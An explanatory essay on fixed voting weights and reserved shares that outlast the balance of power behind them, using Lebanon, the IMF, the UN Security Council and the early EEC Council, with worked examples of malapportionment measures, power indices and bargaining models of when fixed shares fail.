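# Fixed voting weights and quotas that outlived the balance of power behind them

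## What it means to write a balance of power into voting rules

From 1943 until 1989, Lebanon's parliament had six Christian seats for every five Muslim ones. The country's last official census was in 1932, according to PSA Parliaments (2024), a group within the UK's Political Studies Association. Governments deliberately avoided another. According to the Library of Congress's country study, which describes Lebanon as of 1987, Christian communities feared that they would eventually lose their privileges if a census showed a Muslim majority.

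When states, provinces or religious communities agree to make decisions together, they have to settle how many votes each will have, usually taking into account which of them are populous, rich or strong at the time. They then set down the division in a constitution or treaty, or leave it as an unwritten understanding. Populations, economies and armies keep changing, but the members who would lose from a new division often have enough votes to block it.

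### The basic terms

A member's vote share is the fraction of all votes or seats that it holds. Its voting power is how often its vote can change the outcome, which may be far more or far less often than its vote share suggests. A reserved share is a fraction of seats or posts that the rules set aside for a named group. Lebanon reserves parliamentary seats by electoral district, so a district with five seats might have two for Maronite Christians, two for Sunni Muslims and one for the Druze. Only members of a sect may stand for its seats, but voters of every sect may vote for them (Foreign Policy Research Institute [FPRI], 2016).

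The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial crises, divides votes among its 191 member countries mainly by how much each pays in. This capital subscription, called the member's quota, is meant to reflect its place in the world economy. The quota determines both how much a member can borrow and how many votes it has (IMF 2023). But under an amendment to the Fund's treaty, printed in a document of the Parliament of Australia, members share 5.502% of the votes equally (the "basic votes") and only the rest follow quotas.

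An IMF member's share of quotas differs slightly from its share of votes, and the difference is enough to cause errors. Chatham House's *The IMF must keep pace with a changing world economy* (2025) puts India's voting weight at 2.75%, whereas Petróczy's *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) lists 2.63%. The higher figure appears to be India's share of quotas. Quota-based votes make up 94.498% of all votes, and 94.498% of 2.75 is 2.60. India's equal part of the basic votes (5.502% divided by 191 members) adds 0.03, which gives Petróczy's figure.

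"Quota" has three meanings in this field. In the mathematics of voting, it means the number of votes needed to pass a decision, so Petróczy, who applies that mathematics to the IMF, calls the Fund's quotas "voting weights" instead. In writing on divided societies, it often means seats reserved for a particular community. *The Distribution of Power in the Lebanese Parliament Revisited* (Diss and Steffen, 2017) uses it for the majority requirement, even though the parliament it analyses is well known for communal quotas. It is safer to write "threshold" for the number or fraction of votes needed, "reserved share" for communal seats, and "IMF quota" for a member's subscription to the Fund.

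An institution can set different thresholds for different decisions. At the IMF, most day-to-day decisions, such as approving a loan programme, need 50% of the votes and major policy decisions need 85%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress. The United States holds 16.49% of the votes, so the other 190 members, with 83.51%, cannot reach 85% without it. This gives the United States a veto, the ability of one member or group to block a decision alone, although no article of the treaty grants it one. The UN Charter gives a veto to five states by name. This difference matters to drafters because the American veto would disappear if the country's vote share fell to 15%, while a veto granted by name lasts as long as the text does.

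Finally, a rule is entrenched when it is harder to change than ordinary rules. Lebanon's parliament passes ordinary laws by simple majority but needs two thirds to change the constitution, according to Diss and Steffen. Amending the IMF's treaty takes three fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes, according to the IMF's list of thresholds. But a rule can last for decades with little legal protection. The Library of Congress' *The National Pact* describes the 1943 agreement behind Lebanon's division of power as an unwritten, interim measure, which its framers hoped would matter less as national feeling grew.

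### Three kinds of founding balance

Judging whether a vote share is too large or too small requires a baseline to compare it with, and founding bargains draw on three kinds.

Population is the most familiar baseline, so a community with a third of the people expects about a third of the seats. Economic weight is the usual baseline where members supply capital, as they do at the IMF and the World Bank. One argument for using it comes from Blomberg and Broz, whose 2007 model Petróczy summarises. They treat the IMF as a form of insurance that rich countries fund for poor ones, and in their model rich countries contribute more willingly when contributions bring votes.

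The remaining kind of power is the capacity to fight or walk away. A party that could win a civil war, boycott an election or set up a rival institution can ask for more votes than its population or output would justify, because the others need its agreement. China is a peaceful example. For years it was dissatisfied with its share of the votes at the existing lenders, and many observers count this among its motives for creating the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016, where it holds 26.4% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026).

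Dividing seats by population, economic output or military strength can give very different results, as an invented case shows. Two provinces, Coast and Upland, form a union with an assembly of 100 seats. Coast has 70% of the people and 80% of the economic output, but Upland has half of the trained soldiers and controls the only road inland. Upland would get 30 seats in proportion to population, or 20 in proportion to output. It refuses both, and the provinces settle on 50 each. That division is exactly proportional to soldiers, but it gives Upland 20 seats more than its population would justify and 30 more than its output would. All of these descriptions are correct, so people who disagree about whether the division is proportional can't settle the argument until they say which baseline they mean.

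Negotiators rarely keep to one baseline. Jaulin (2009), in *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat*, reconstructs how Lebanon arrived at its ratio in the summer of 1943. The parties argued from head counts, but they also argued about emigrants, whom earlier rules had counted only if they paid tax. Muslim leaders were also threatening to boycott the elections. A ratio negotiated this way has no single obvious baseline against which later generations can check it.

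### Four update rules

An update rule is the procedure for changing shares after the founding. Suppose that thirty years later Coast has built up its own army, so Upland's share of the soldiers has dropped from 50% to 20%, while people and output have not changed. The update rule the founders chose determines how many of its 50 seats Upland keeps.

They may have chosen none. Upland then keeps its seats until somebody amends the constitution or overthrows it.

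They may have left the shares to negotiation, to be changed whenever both provinces agree. Upland would be giving up seats, so Coast has to offer it something in return or threaten it. Since Coast now has most of the soldiers, its threats are more credible than they were at the founding, and Upland has reason to fear reopening the question.

A scheduled review obliges the members to look at the shares again by a certain date, but not to change them. The IMF's treaty, in the version that Justice Canada publishes, requires a general review of quotas at least every five years and a proposal for adjustment only if the governors think one appropriate. Any change needs 85% of the votes, and no member's quota can change without that member's consent. The review that ended in 2020 produced no increase. The next ended in December 2023 with an increase of 50%, as the IMF records, but members still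 had to consent to it. The increase had not taken effect by April 2026, when Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop* that the Fund's managing director was hoping the US Congress would approve it.

An automatic formula sets shares from data, so nobody has to vote on them again. Members argue instead over which data to use. A formula tied to soldiers would have started Upland at 50 seats and cut it to 20 by the thirtieth year. A formula tied to population would have given it 30 seats on the first day, and Upland would not have signed. Whoever does the count also gains some influence over the result, which nobody has when the number is fixed.

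An institution can use different update rules for different parts of its votes. The IMF's basic votes, which every member receives equally, follow a simple automatic formula. The older text gave each member 250 basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account) of its quota. A member with a quota of 100 million special drawing rights had 1,000 votes from its quota and 250 basic votes, so basic votes made up a fifth of its total. If all quotas grew tenfold, they would make up only about 2.4%, even though no one had proposed reducing the equal part of the vote. The IMF's 2008 reform package therefore replaced the fixed number with a fixed percentage of all votes, so that the equal part keeps its share as quotas grow. A drafter who wants to preserve a balance has to decide whether to fix the number of votes or their share of the total.

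### Drift, and mismatch from the start

A voting share has drifted if it once matched its baseline and the baseline has since moved. If it never matched, it was mismatched from the start. Upland's 50 seats in the invented union fit either description, depending on the baseline. If the baseline is Upland's share of soldiers, its voting share has drifted, because the gap was zero at the founding and is 30 points now. If the baseline is Upland's share of the population, its voting share was mismatched from the start, because the gap was 20 points at the founding and is the same now.

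The mismatch between China's IMF vote share and its economy is mainly a case of drift. China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, while Petróczy puts its vote share at 6.08%. Measured against population, the US Senate was mismatched from the start, because its founders deliberately gave large and small states the same number of senators.

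A reformer who updates a share that has drifted can claim to be restoring what the parties agreed. But if the founders deliberately set the share above the baseline, the same correction undoes the agreement, and the party whose share is cut can fairly object that it would never have joined on those terms. That objection has limits, because the people who made the bargain may be long dead and those who live under it with fewer votes never consented to it. Still, the reformer then needs an argument from fairness or changed circumstances, not from the original bargain.

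With either kind of gap, a member may have chosen its own under-representation. The United States, for example, has a smaller share of IMF votes than of world output. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States let its share fall as a matter of policy, to make room for new members and to reduce its financial commitment, while taking care to keep its veto. Agreement on the baseline also does not by itself close either kind of gap. Governments have repeatedly promised since 1944 that votes at the World Bank would reflect weight in the world economy, but *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) still finds China, India and Indonesia markedly under-represented.

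### The drafter's choices and the cases

Anyone who drafts or judges such a rule first needs a way to measure how far votes, voting power and the baseline differ. The drafter then has to decide whether to fix shares at all. Fixed shares can reassure a group that fears being outvoted, but they also bind people who had no part in the bargain. They can belong to groups that the constitution names or to whichever parties win votes. Bosnia and Herzegovina's 1995 constitution names the groups, and reserves the three seats of the state presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb.

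The drafters must then set the numbers. In 1943, Lebanon's founders based theirs on a disputed population count. The constitution of Cyprus, in force from 1960, gave Turkish Cypriots 30% of the seats in parliament although they made up less than a fifth of the population.

The drafter must also decide how hard the shares should be to amend. The US Constitution of 1787 gives each state two senators and forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. The UN Charter of 1945 goes further for the five permanent members of the Security Council, each of which can block any amendment, including one that would end its own veto.

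The IMF has relied on periodic reviews to update its quotas since its founding treaty of 1944. After Congress failed to redistribute seats in the US House of Representatives following the 1920 census, it passed a law in 1929 that allowed later redistributions to happen automatically, without a new act each time. When a rule has already broken down, the parties must renegotiate it, as Lebanon's surviving deputies did in the Taif Agreement of 1989, which ended the six-to-five ratio and gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats.

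This record is relevant to people who design AI systems to act for several parties. They may have to fix the weight given to each party's aims before anyone knows how the parties' numbers, wealth or strength will change.

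## Measuring the gap between votes and power

Analysts can measure the gap by comparing each member's share of the votes with its share of a chosen baseline. They also need to check each member's voting power, which may be small or zero even when the two shares are equal.

### Comparing vote shares with a baseline

The representation ratio is a member's vote share divided by its share of the baseline. A ratio of 1 means exact proportion, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the member has half the votes that proportion would give it. To describe a whole institution, the deviation index adds up the gaps of all its members:

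D = ½ Σ |vᵢ − bᵢ|

Here vᵢ is member i's share of the votes and bᵢ is its share of the baseline. The formula halves the sum because the sum counts each misplaced vote twice, once as one member's surplus and once as another's shortfall. D is therefore the fraction of all votes that would have to move between members for vote shares to match baseline shares.

An invented union of three members, Alder, Birch and Cedar, can illustrate the gap, with economic output as the baseline. The founders divide 100 votes among the members, and the division stays the same for the next thirty years while Cedar industrialises.

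| Member | Vote share | Output share at founding | Ratio at founding | Output share 30 years later | Ratio 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50% | 45% | 1.11 | 30% | 1.67 |
| Birch | 30% | 35% | 0.86 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Cedar | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 40% | 0.50 |

At the founding, D is ½ (5 + 5 + 0), or 5%. Thirty years later it is ½ (20 + 0 + 20), or 20%, so the small initial mismatch has grown by 15 percentage points. Birch has gained no votes, but its share of the votes now matches its share of the union's economy because its economy grew more slowly than the union's.

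D can hide differences that matter to particular members. In *Malapportionment in Space and Time*, Kamahara, Wada and Kasuya (2021) imagine four states with 1%, 4%, 15% and 80% of the voters and six seats to share. Each state gets one seat, and the remaining two both go either to the state with 4% or to the state with 15%. D is 63.3% in both cases, although the first allocation favours a much smaller state. Kamahara et al. prefer a logarithmic measure, which is 1.11 for the first allocation and 0.99 for the second. The two measures correlate strongly across their data, so D is good enough for comparing countries, but a choice between two allocations should also take account of each member's ratio.

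Lawyers and journalists often use a cruder figure, the number of voters per seat in the largest district divided by the number in the smallest. Kamahara and colleagues report that Japan's Supreme Court relied on this ratio when it found an "unconstitutional situation" in lower-house elections where the ratio exceeded 2. It is easy to understand, but it ignores every district except those two. The familiar comparison between the largest and smallest US states has the same weakness.

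### Findings for national legislatures

Political scientists call the gap malapportionment when the votes are seats in a legislature and the baseline is the population or electorate of each district. Samuels and Snyder (2001), in *The Value of a Vote*, measured it with the deviation index in 78 countries. Lower chambers elected from single-member districts tended to be more malapportioned than other lower chambers. This is unsurprising because a country that elects its whole chamber from one nationwide district, as Israel does, scores zero on the index, and once a country is divided into districts, each district's share of seats can differ from its share of people. Upper chambers, many of which represent territories, were more malapportioned on average than lower ones.

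Samuels and Snyder had one election per country, all from 1986 to 1999, so their figures cannot show how malapportionment changed over time. A dataset that Ong and colleagues published in 2017 covers 160 countries, again with one election each. Kamahara and colleagues assembled data on 440 lower-chamber elections held in 112 countries between 1925 and 2017. India did not readjust its electoral boundaries between 1977 and 2004, and malapportionment rose over that period as people moved. Kamahara and colleagues treat such inaction as a political choice, since legislators from over-represented districts benefit from it.

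Latin America was the most malapportioned region in the most recent elections in the data, though there was little information on Africa. This fits Snyder and Samuels's earlier warning in *Devaluing the Vote in Latin America* (2001) that malapportionment was a serious and neglected threat to the fairness of democracy in many of the region's countries.

### The choice of baseline

All these figures depend on the baseline, and even when the baseline is population, people can disagree about whom to count. Samuels and Snyder mostly counted residents, Kamahara and colleagues counted voters, and Lebanon's negotiators argued over whether to include emigrants.

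Economic output is harder to compare across countries because there are two standard ways to do it. One converts each country's output into a common currency at market exchange rates. The other, purchasing-power parity, also adjusts for price differences between countries. Suppose the output shares in the table use market rates, and prices in Cedar are half of those elsewhere. At purchasing-power parity, Cedar's output at the founding counts as 40 rather than 20, which brings the total to 120. Its share rises to 33%, ahead of Birch's 29%, and D rises from 5% to 13%. Birch, which had looked under-represented, now has a slightly larger share of the votes than of output.

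China's economy is smaller than that of the United States at market exchange rates but larger at purchasing-power parity. Market rates better indicate how much foreign currency a member can pay into a common fund, while purchasing-power parity better reflects how much its people produce and consume. The IMF's quota formula blends the two.

Military strength has no agreed measure. India has more soldiers than the United States but spends a fraction as much on its forces, and neither figure reflects nuclear weapons, allies or terrain. Founders who bargain under threat of war may disagree about who would win.

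It makes sense, then, to calculate the gap for every baseline a party could reasonably propose. If Cedar's prices are still half of everyone else's after thirty years, its representation ratio is 0.50 at market rates and 0.35 at purchasing-power parity, so it has too few votes on either measure. At the founding, its ratio was 1.00 at market rates but 0.60 at purchasing-power parity.

### From votes to voting power

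Suppose the union needs 51 of its 100 votes to pass a decision. Alder can reach 51 with either partner, while Birch and Cedar together have only 50. Alder therefore has a veto, and Birch's ten extra votes give it no more power than Cedar, because each can help pass a decision only by joining Alder.

Two indices measure this gap. The Penrose–Banzhaf index, named after Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf and often called the Banzhaf index, considers every possible combination of yes votes and counts how often each member is critical. A member is critical in a winning combination if the proposal would fail without its vote. The union has three winning combinations: Alder with Birch, Alder with Cedar, and all three together. Alder is critical in all three, and Birch and Cedar in one each. Their shares of the five critical votes give them 60%, 20% and 20% of the voting power.

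Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the other index in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. In their index, members join a coalition one at a time, and the member whose votes bring the total up to the threshold is called pivotal. Each member's share of power is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal. Alder is pivotal in four of the six possible orders, and Birch and Cedar in one each, so their shares are 67%, 17% and 17%.

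If a reformer now moves twenty votes from Alder to Cedar to match market output thirty years on, the members have 30, 30 and 40 votes, and D falls to zero. But any two members can then pass a decision, and none can pass or block one alone, so both indices give each member a third of the power, even though Cedar has 40% of the output and votes.

Voting power depends on the threshold as much as on the vote shares. Petróczy calculates that at the IMF's 50% threshold the United States has 23.26% of the Banzhaf power with 16.49% of the votes, while Japan has 5.54% of the power with 6.14% of the votes. Votes and power would match most closely at a threshold of 58% or 59%. At 58%, the United States would have 16.93% of the power. But decisions would be harder to pass, since only about 26% of all possible coalitions would have enough votes, compared with about half under a simple majority.

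### Luxembourg in the 1958 Council

The textbook example of votes without power comes from the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes.

Luxembourg's single vote could matter only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes between them, one short of the quota. That could never happen, because every other member had an even number of votes. Luxembourg therefore had 5.9% of the votes but no power on either the Banzhaf or the Shapley–Shubik index. Belgium, with 11.8% of the votes, had 14.3% of the power on the Banzhaf index and 15% on the Shapley–Shubik index.

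The treaty was less harsh on Luxembourg than the textbooks suggest. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that 12 votes were enough only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. In other weighted votes, a decision also needed the support of four of the six states. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. Every state also had a veto during a transition period that ended in December 1965.

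### The Security Council with 11 and 15 members

Until 1965 the UN Security Council had 11 members and needed seven votes to pass a resolution, including those of all five permanent members. Since then it has had 15 members and needed nine votes, again including all five. (The calculations below assume that nobody abstains.)

Under the present rule, an elected member is pivotal in the Shapley–Shubik sense only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members and three other elected ones. It joins ninth in one of every 15 orderings. The eight members ahead of it are then equally likely to be any of 3,003 groups, 84 of which include all five permanent members. Its share of the power is therefore 84 ÷ 3,003 ÷ 15, or 0.19%. The same calculation for the old Council gives 5 ÷ 210 ÷ 11, or 0.22%.

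| Share of voting power | 11 members | 15 members |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent member, Shapley–Shubik | 19.74% | 19.63% |
| One elected member, Shapley–Shubik | 0.22% | 0.19% |
| One permanent member, Banzhaf | 18.10% | 16.69% |
| One elected member, Banzhaf | 1.59% | 1.65% |

The two standard power indices differ on whether the enlargement gave each elected member more or less power. On the Shapley–Shubik index, the elected members' combined share rose slightly, but it is now split among ten members instead of six, so each has less. A permanent member went from 91 times as powerful as an elected one to 105 times, figures that the mathematics website Gonit Sora also calculates in *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) reports that the enlargement raised each elected member's power on the Banzhaf index and lowered each permanent member's.

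The indices differ even more on the size of the gap. In *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, Abe (2026) puts a permanent member's power today at roughly 100 times an elected member's on the Shapley–Shubik index, 10 times on Banzhaf and 2.5 times on Deegan–Packel, which considers only winning coalitions that need every member. Abe notes that critics of a voting rule can pick the index that makes power look concentrated, and its supporters can pick one that makes it look less so.

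Vote shares are also an unreliable measure of power in the UN Security Council, because the same rule can be written with different weights. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) shows that the Council's rule is equivalent to one with no veto, in which each permanent member has seven votes, each elected member has one, and a proposal needs 39 to pass. Exactly the same coalitions win under both versions, but a permanent member's share of the votes is 6.7% when every member has one vote and 15.6% in the weighted version.

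### Objections to the indices, and replies

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. The Shapley–Shubik index treats every coalition size as equally likely, and every coalition of a given size as equally likely. The two indices can give very different results. In Petróczy's example, one voter has 20% of the votes and 200 small voters share the rest equally, under a 50% threshold. The large voter has 98% of the power on the Banzhaf index and 25% on Shapley–Shubik. If the small voters toss coins, the large voter nearly always decides because their votes split almost evenly. If they tend to agree with one another, they often decide without the large voter.

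*Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) argues that the classical indices can greatly overstate a member's bargaining power, because many of the coalitions in which that member is critical would never form. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) recalculates Shapley–Shubik power after ruling out coalitions between hostile parties, for bodies including Bosnia and Herzegovina's House of Representatives, and finds that power can shift considerably when many parties are at odds. The Shapley–Shubik index also assumes that members join a coalition in random order, which is hard to believe. *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) points out that Shapley and Shubik themselves called this only a "convenient conceptual device".

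At high thresholds, the Banzhaf index can fail to show that a member has a veto. When the IMF needs 85% of the votes, the United States has 2.90% of the Banzhaf power according to Petróczy, the same as Japan, China and Germany, although only the United States can block a decision by itself. If members voted by coin toss, as the index assumes, they would rarely reach 85%, and the coalitions that did would have almost no votes to spare, so nearly all of them would also fail without Japan. Anyone who uses the index therefore has to check for vetoes separately.

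Measures based on voting weights and quotas leave out influence outside the voting rule. When France boycotted the Community's Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, kept the members talking and chaired the meetings that ended the crisis in January 1966. According to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, the compromise he proposed gave every state an informal veto where its vital interests were at stake, weeks after the formal veto had expired.

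The usual reply is that the indices evaluate voting rules rather than predict votes. Shapley and Shubik offered theirs as an "a priori" method that ignores what members want and whom they like. The game theorist Robert Aumann said of such measures that "they are indicators, not predictions", and compared them to different maps of the same object. Users can also add what they know about how members vote. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* treats Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as a bloc that casts its five votes together once two of the three agree. Luxembourg's Shapley–Shubik share then rises from zero to 10%, the same as each of its partners'.

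This reply is more convincing for someone drafting a rule, who cannot know which members will be enemies in fifty years and would be unwise to build today's alliances into the calculation, than for someone judging an old rule, who has decades of votes and quarrels to consult. Both can rely on the results that don't depend on the choice of index, such as whether a member's vote can ever change the outcome and which members can block a decision alone. When members differ only in how many votes they hold, the two standard indices also rank them in the same order. The indices can still give different ratios, so a claim that one member is a hundred times as powerful as another is much less reliable.

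## Deciding whether to fix shares: the case for commitment and the case for flexibility

Founders who fix vote shares permanently can expect a gap to open between those shares and any baseline that changes. They may still be right to fix them, because otherwise the parties have to defend their shares again after every election, census or change in military strength, and a party that expects to weaken may refuse to join.

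### Majority votes over the shares themselves

Suppose three communities, North, Centre and South, must divide 100 public posts, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. North and Centre agree to take 50 each. South has nothing, so it offers Centre 60 posts to change sides and keeps 40. North then offers South 50 and takes 50 itself, which leaves Centre with nothing. Centre can now win North back by offering 60.

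No division of the posts is stable, because at least one community always holds some, and the other two can take them and split them so that both gain. Even a near-equal division of 34, 33 and 33 can be overturned, because two communities can take everything and have 50 each. Real coalitions last longer than this suggests, since new deals take time and parties remember who deserted them, but the community left out always has something to offer one of the others.

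Fixing the shares at 34, 33 and 33 stops the contest, as long as the same majority can't amend the rule. But the example is an argument against letting a simple majority set the shares, and some flexible rules also prevent that. If every change needs the consent of all three communities, any division that leaves no posts unfilled is stable, because a change that helps one community hurts another. An automatic formula also stops the majority from setting the shares, provided the majority doesn't control the count.

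### Numbers that parties can converge on

The parties still have to choose the numbers, and many different divisions may be better for everyone than no agreement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people in this position look for a solution that stands out. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. A focal point is a solution that people converge on because each expects the others to expect it. In bargaining over seats, it might be an equal split, the proportions in the last census or a ratio the parties have used before, such as Lebanon's six to five.

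A conspicuous number is also easier to defend after the founding. No outside authority can enforce a constitution against a government that controls the army. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) argues that enforcement therefore depends on citizens or elites acting together. Anyone who resists alone is likely to lose, so people need assurance that others will recognise the same violation and respond to it. A written rule helps by defining what counts as a violation. A number does this especially well, because anyone can count whether a community has 30 of 100 seats, while rivals can dispute whether it is "fairly represented".

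Elkins and colleagues compare this situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but the comparison doesn't quite fit. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by not resisting even when everyone else resists, so a clearer rule wouldn't change anyone's choice. Their argument works if people are willing to resist once they expect enough others to.

The drawback is that a conspicuous number is hard to adjust. If a community with 30 seats agrees to 28, it may reasonably fear a further cut to 25, because no other number has the same standing as 30.

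### Promises that a growing party cannot keep

A group that expects to become weaker has the most to gain from a fixed share. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) analyses this position in the case of states. When one state is growing stronger than another, both might prefer a lasting compromise to war. But once the rising state has grown, it can demand better terms, and it cannot credibly promise beforehand that it won't. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if the other side would never attack it.

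Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German and Austrian leaders expected Russia to become stronger and use its strength in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a war, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

In *Commitment Problems and the Spread of Ethnic Conflict* (1998), Fearon applied the argument to newly independent states, where minorities may rebel early because they expect the majority to gain more control of the army and police. *Credible Power Sharing Agreements*, which uses Lebanon and South Africa as case studies, describes a similar fear in negotiations before a transition to democracy, when a minority has no guarantee of how the majority will behave after the vote.

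A fixed share can ease this fear if it outlasts the group's decline. If a minority holds 34 of 100 seats and amending the constitution requires a two-thirds vote, it can block changes to its own position however small it becomes. Strong parties may also want a guarantee before they join, and may insist on a veto, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council did.

But a guaranteed share is itself a promise, which the majority can break if it grows strong enough to ignore the constitution. The 34 seats then protect the minority only as long as the majority would lose more by overturning the guarantee than by leaving it alone.

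### How far strength can shift before a fixed share fails

A simple model gives the conditions under which a fixed share can hold with nobody to enforce it. Two parties, A and B, divide something worth 1 in total, such as control of a state. A holds a fixed share s and B holds the rest. Either can fight for the whole, A would win with probability p, and fighting costs each side c. By fighting, A can expect p − c, so it has no reason to fight while s is at least that much. B can expect 1 − p − c and already holds 1 − s, so it has no reason to fight while s is no more than p + c. The share therefore holds while

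p − c ≤ s ≤ p + c

This is Fearon's "bargaining range", simplified by giving both sides the same costs. He illustrates it with two players who can either agree on how to divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Each expects $30 from fighting (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

Lebanon's Christians held 6/11 of the seats from 1943, which makes s about 0.545. If c is 0.05, the share holds as long as p is between about 0.495 and 0.595. If c is 0.15, p can range from about 0.395 to 0.695. The band is 2c wide, so the more damaging a conflict would be, the more outdated a share can become before anyone would gain by fighting over it. When c is 0.15, A's chance of winning could drop from 69% to 40% while it kept 54.5% of the seats.

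A ratio's survival therefore doesn't prove that it is fair, or even that it still matches the balance of strength. The party with fewer votes than its numbers or strength would justify may have too much to lose from fighting. Fighting may also harm one party more than the other. If the harm would be only 0.05 for A but 0.25 for B, perhaps because B's people live where the fighting would take place, B will tolerate any share for A up to p + 0.25. If A had a 40% chance of winning, it could then keep 65% of the seats.

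Even when p moves outside the band, the parties don't have to fight. Suppose c is 0.05 and A's chance of winning has fallen to 0.35. B can expect 0.60 from fighting but holds only about 0.455 under the old division. Any share for A between 0.30 and 0.40 would leave both better off than a fight. This is the main argument for flexibility, since an update rule could bring A's share down to 0.40 before B tried to lower it by force.

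### Shifts too large for a fixed or a flexible rule

The weakness of a flexible rule is that A can foresee the cut in its share. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning a fight today, everyone knows that this will fall to 30%, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Neither side gains by fighting if A's share is between 0.60 and 0.80 today, or between 0.20 and 0.40 later, so no fixed share prevents fighting in both periods. A flexible rule would later cut A's share to 0.40 or less, because B could then expect 0.60 from fighting. But A can expect 0.60 if it fights now. If it cares mainly about the long run, it will fight now, even if B offers it everything until the balance shifts.

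If A's chance falls only from 70% to 55%, the bands are 0.60 to 0.80 and 0.45 to 0.65. They overlap between 0.60 and 0.65, so a fixed share of 0.62 holds throughout.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a general version of this condition. He assumes that fighting destroys a fraction d of whatever is at stake, which makes the band run from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d. If the probability of winning is about to shift by Δ, and the parties care enough about the future, the side that is about to weaken will fight when

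Δ(1 − d) > d

This is the same as saying that the old and new bands don't overlap. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the total, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points, but if it would destroy a tenth, a shift of just over 11 points is enough. Speed matters as well as size, because the condition in Powell's model applies to the shift from one period to the next. A large change spread over many periods may leave room for a settlement in each.

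Drafters can't control how fast populations or armies change, but seats and vetoes are themselves sources of strength, so drafters can at least avoid reallocating them in ways that shift power suddenly. Powell discusses the equivalent problem with territory such as the Golan Heights, where a concession also weakens a state's position in the next round of bargaining. He reports Fearon's surprising result that states will make a long series of such concessions without fighting if each one changes their strength only slightly. A concession that changes it abruptly, such as surrendering a mountain pass, can lead to war. Powell adds that the jump must be fairly large, at least d/(1 − d), to make war certain.

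In a legislature, losing a seat matters more when it leaves a group with too few seats to block a decision. If constitutional amendments need two thirds of 100 seats, a group that goes from 40 seats to 35 keeps its veto, while one that goes from 34 to 33 loses it. A reform that takes one seat may therefore meet more resistance than one that takes five.

### What the model leaves out

Both parties in the model know p, but in reality each has private information about its own strength and a motive to exaggerate or hide it. If both players in Fearon's $100 example are sure they will win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of the money can give both that much. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had about an even chance. Japan could not easily correct Russia's mistake, because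 Russia had no reason to believe claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. A share can therefore fail even when the true p lies well inside the band.

Powell doubts that such mistakes explain long wars, because the two sides learn about each other as they fight. He cites Fearon's finding that 70 of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Commitment problems may explain those wars better.

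The model also treats each party as one person, although a community's leaders may gain from a fight that its members would rather avoid. Powell gives a version with two factions inside one state, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that fighting would destroy a fifth of the total and that A has an even chance of winning. If A acted as one, it would accept any share above 0.40, and B would concede up to 0.60. But suppose the faction in charge of A keeps 80% of whatever A holds and leaves 20% to its rival. Suppose also that this faction has a 40% chance of staying in charge after a compromise and a 90% chance after a victory. It would then refuse any share for A below about 0.67, which is more than B would concede.

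Outside patrons can change p suddenly by sending or withdrawing troops. Elkins and colleagues suggest that constitutions written under foreign occupation may be less stable for this reason, since the power that enforces them eventually leaves. Peace has costs too, which the simple model ignores. A party may have to keep an army or militia ready for decades to deter an attack, and Powell shows that it may prefer one war to paying for that force indefinitely. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union might push the United States into starting a war.

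When there are more than two groups, or wealth is concentrated in one region, a single share can't reflect everything that matters. In a model by Morelli and Rohner (2010), giving a group too little for its strength is most likely to cause a war over the whole state, while one cause of any war of secession is that a region gets too little for its resources. A share that is large enough for a group's strength may therefore be too small for its region's resources, or the reverse, and still give the group a reason to fight.

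### Evidence on how long agreements last

The largest body of evidence concerns whole constitutions. Elkins and colleagues identified 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. They estimate that more than half of all constitutions last less than 20 years, and another abstract of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean lifespan of 17 years.

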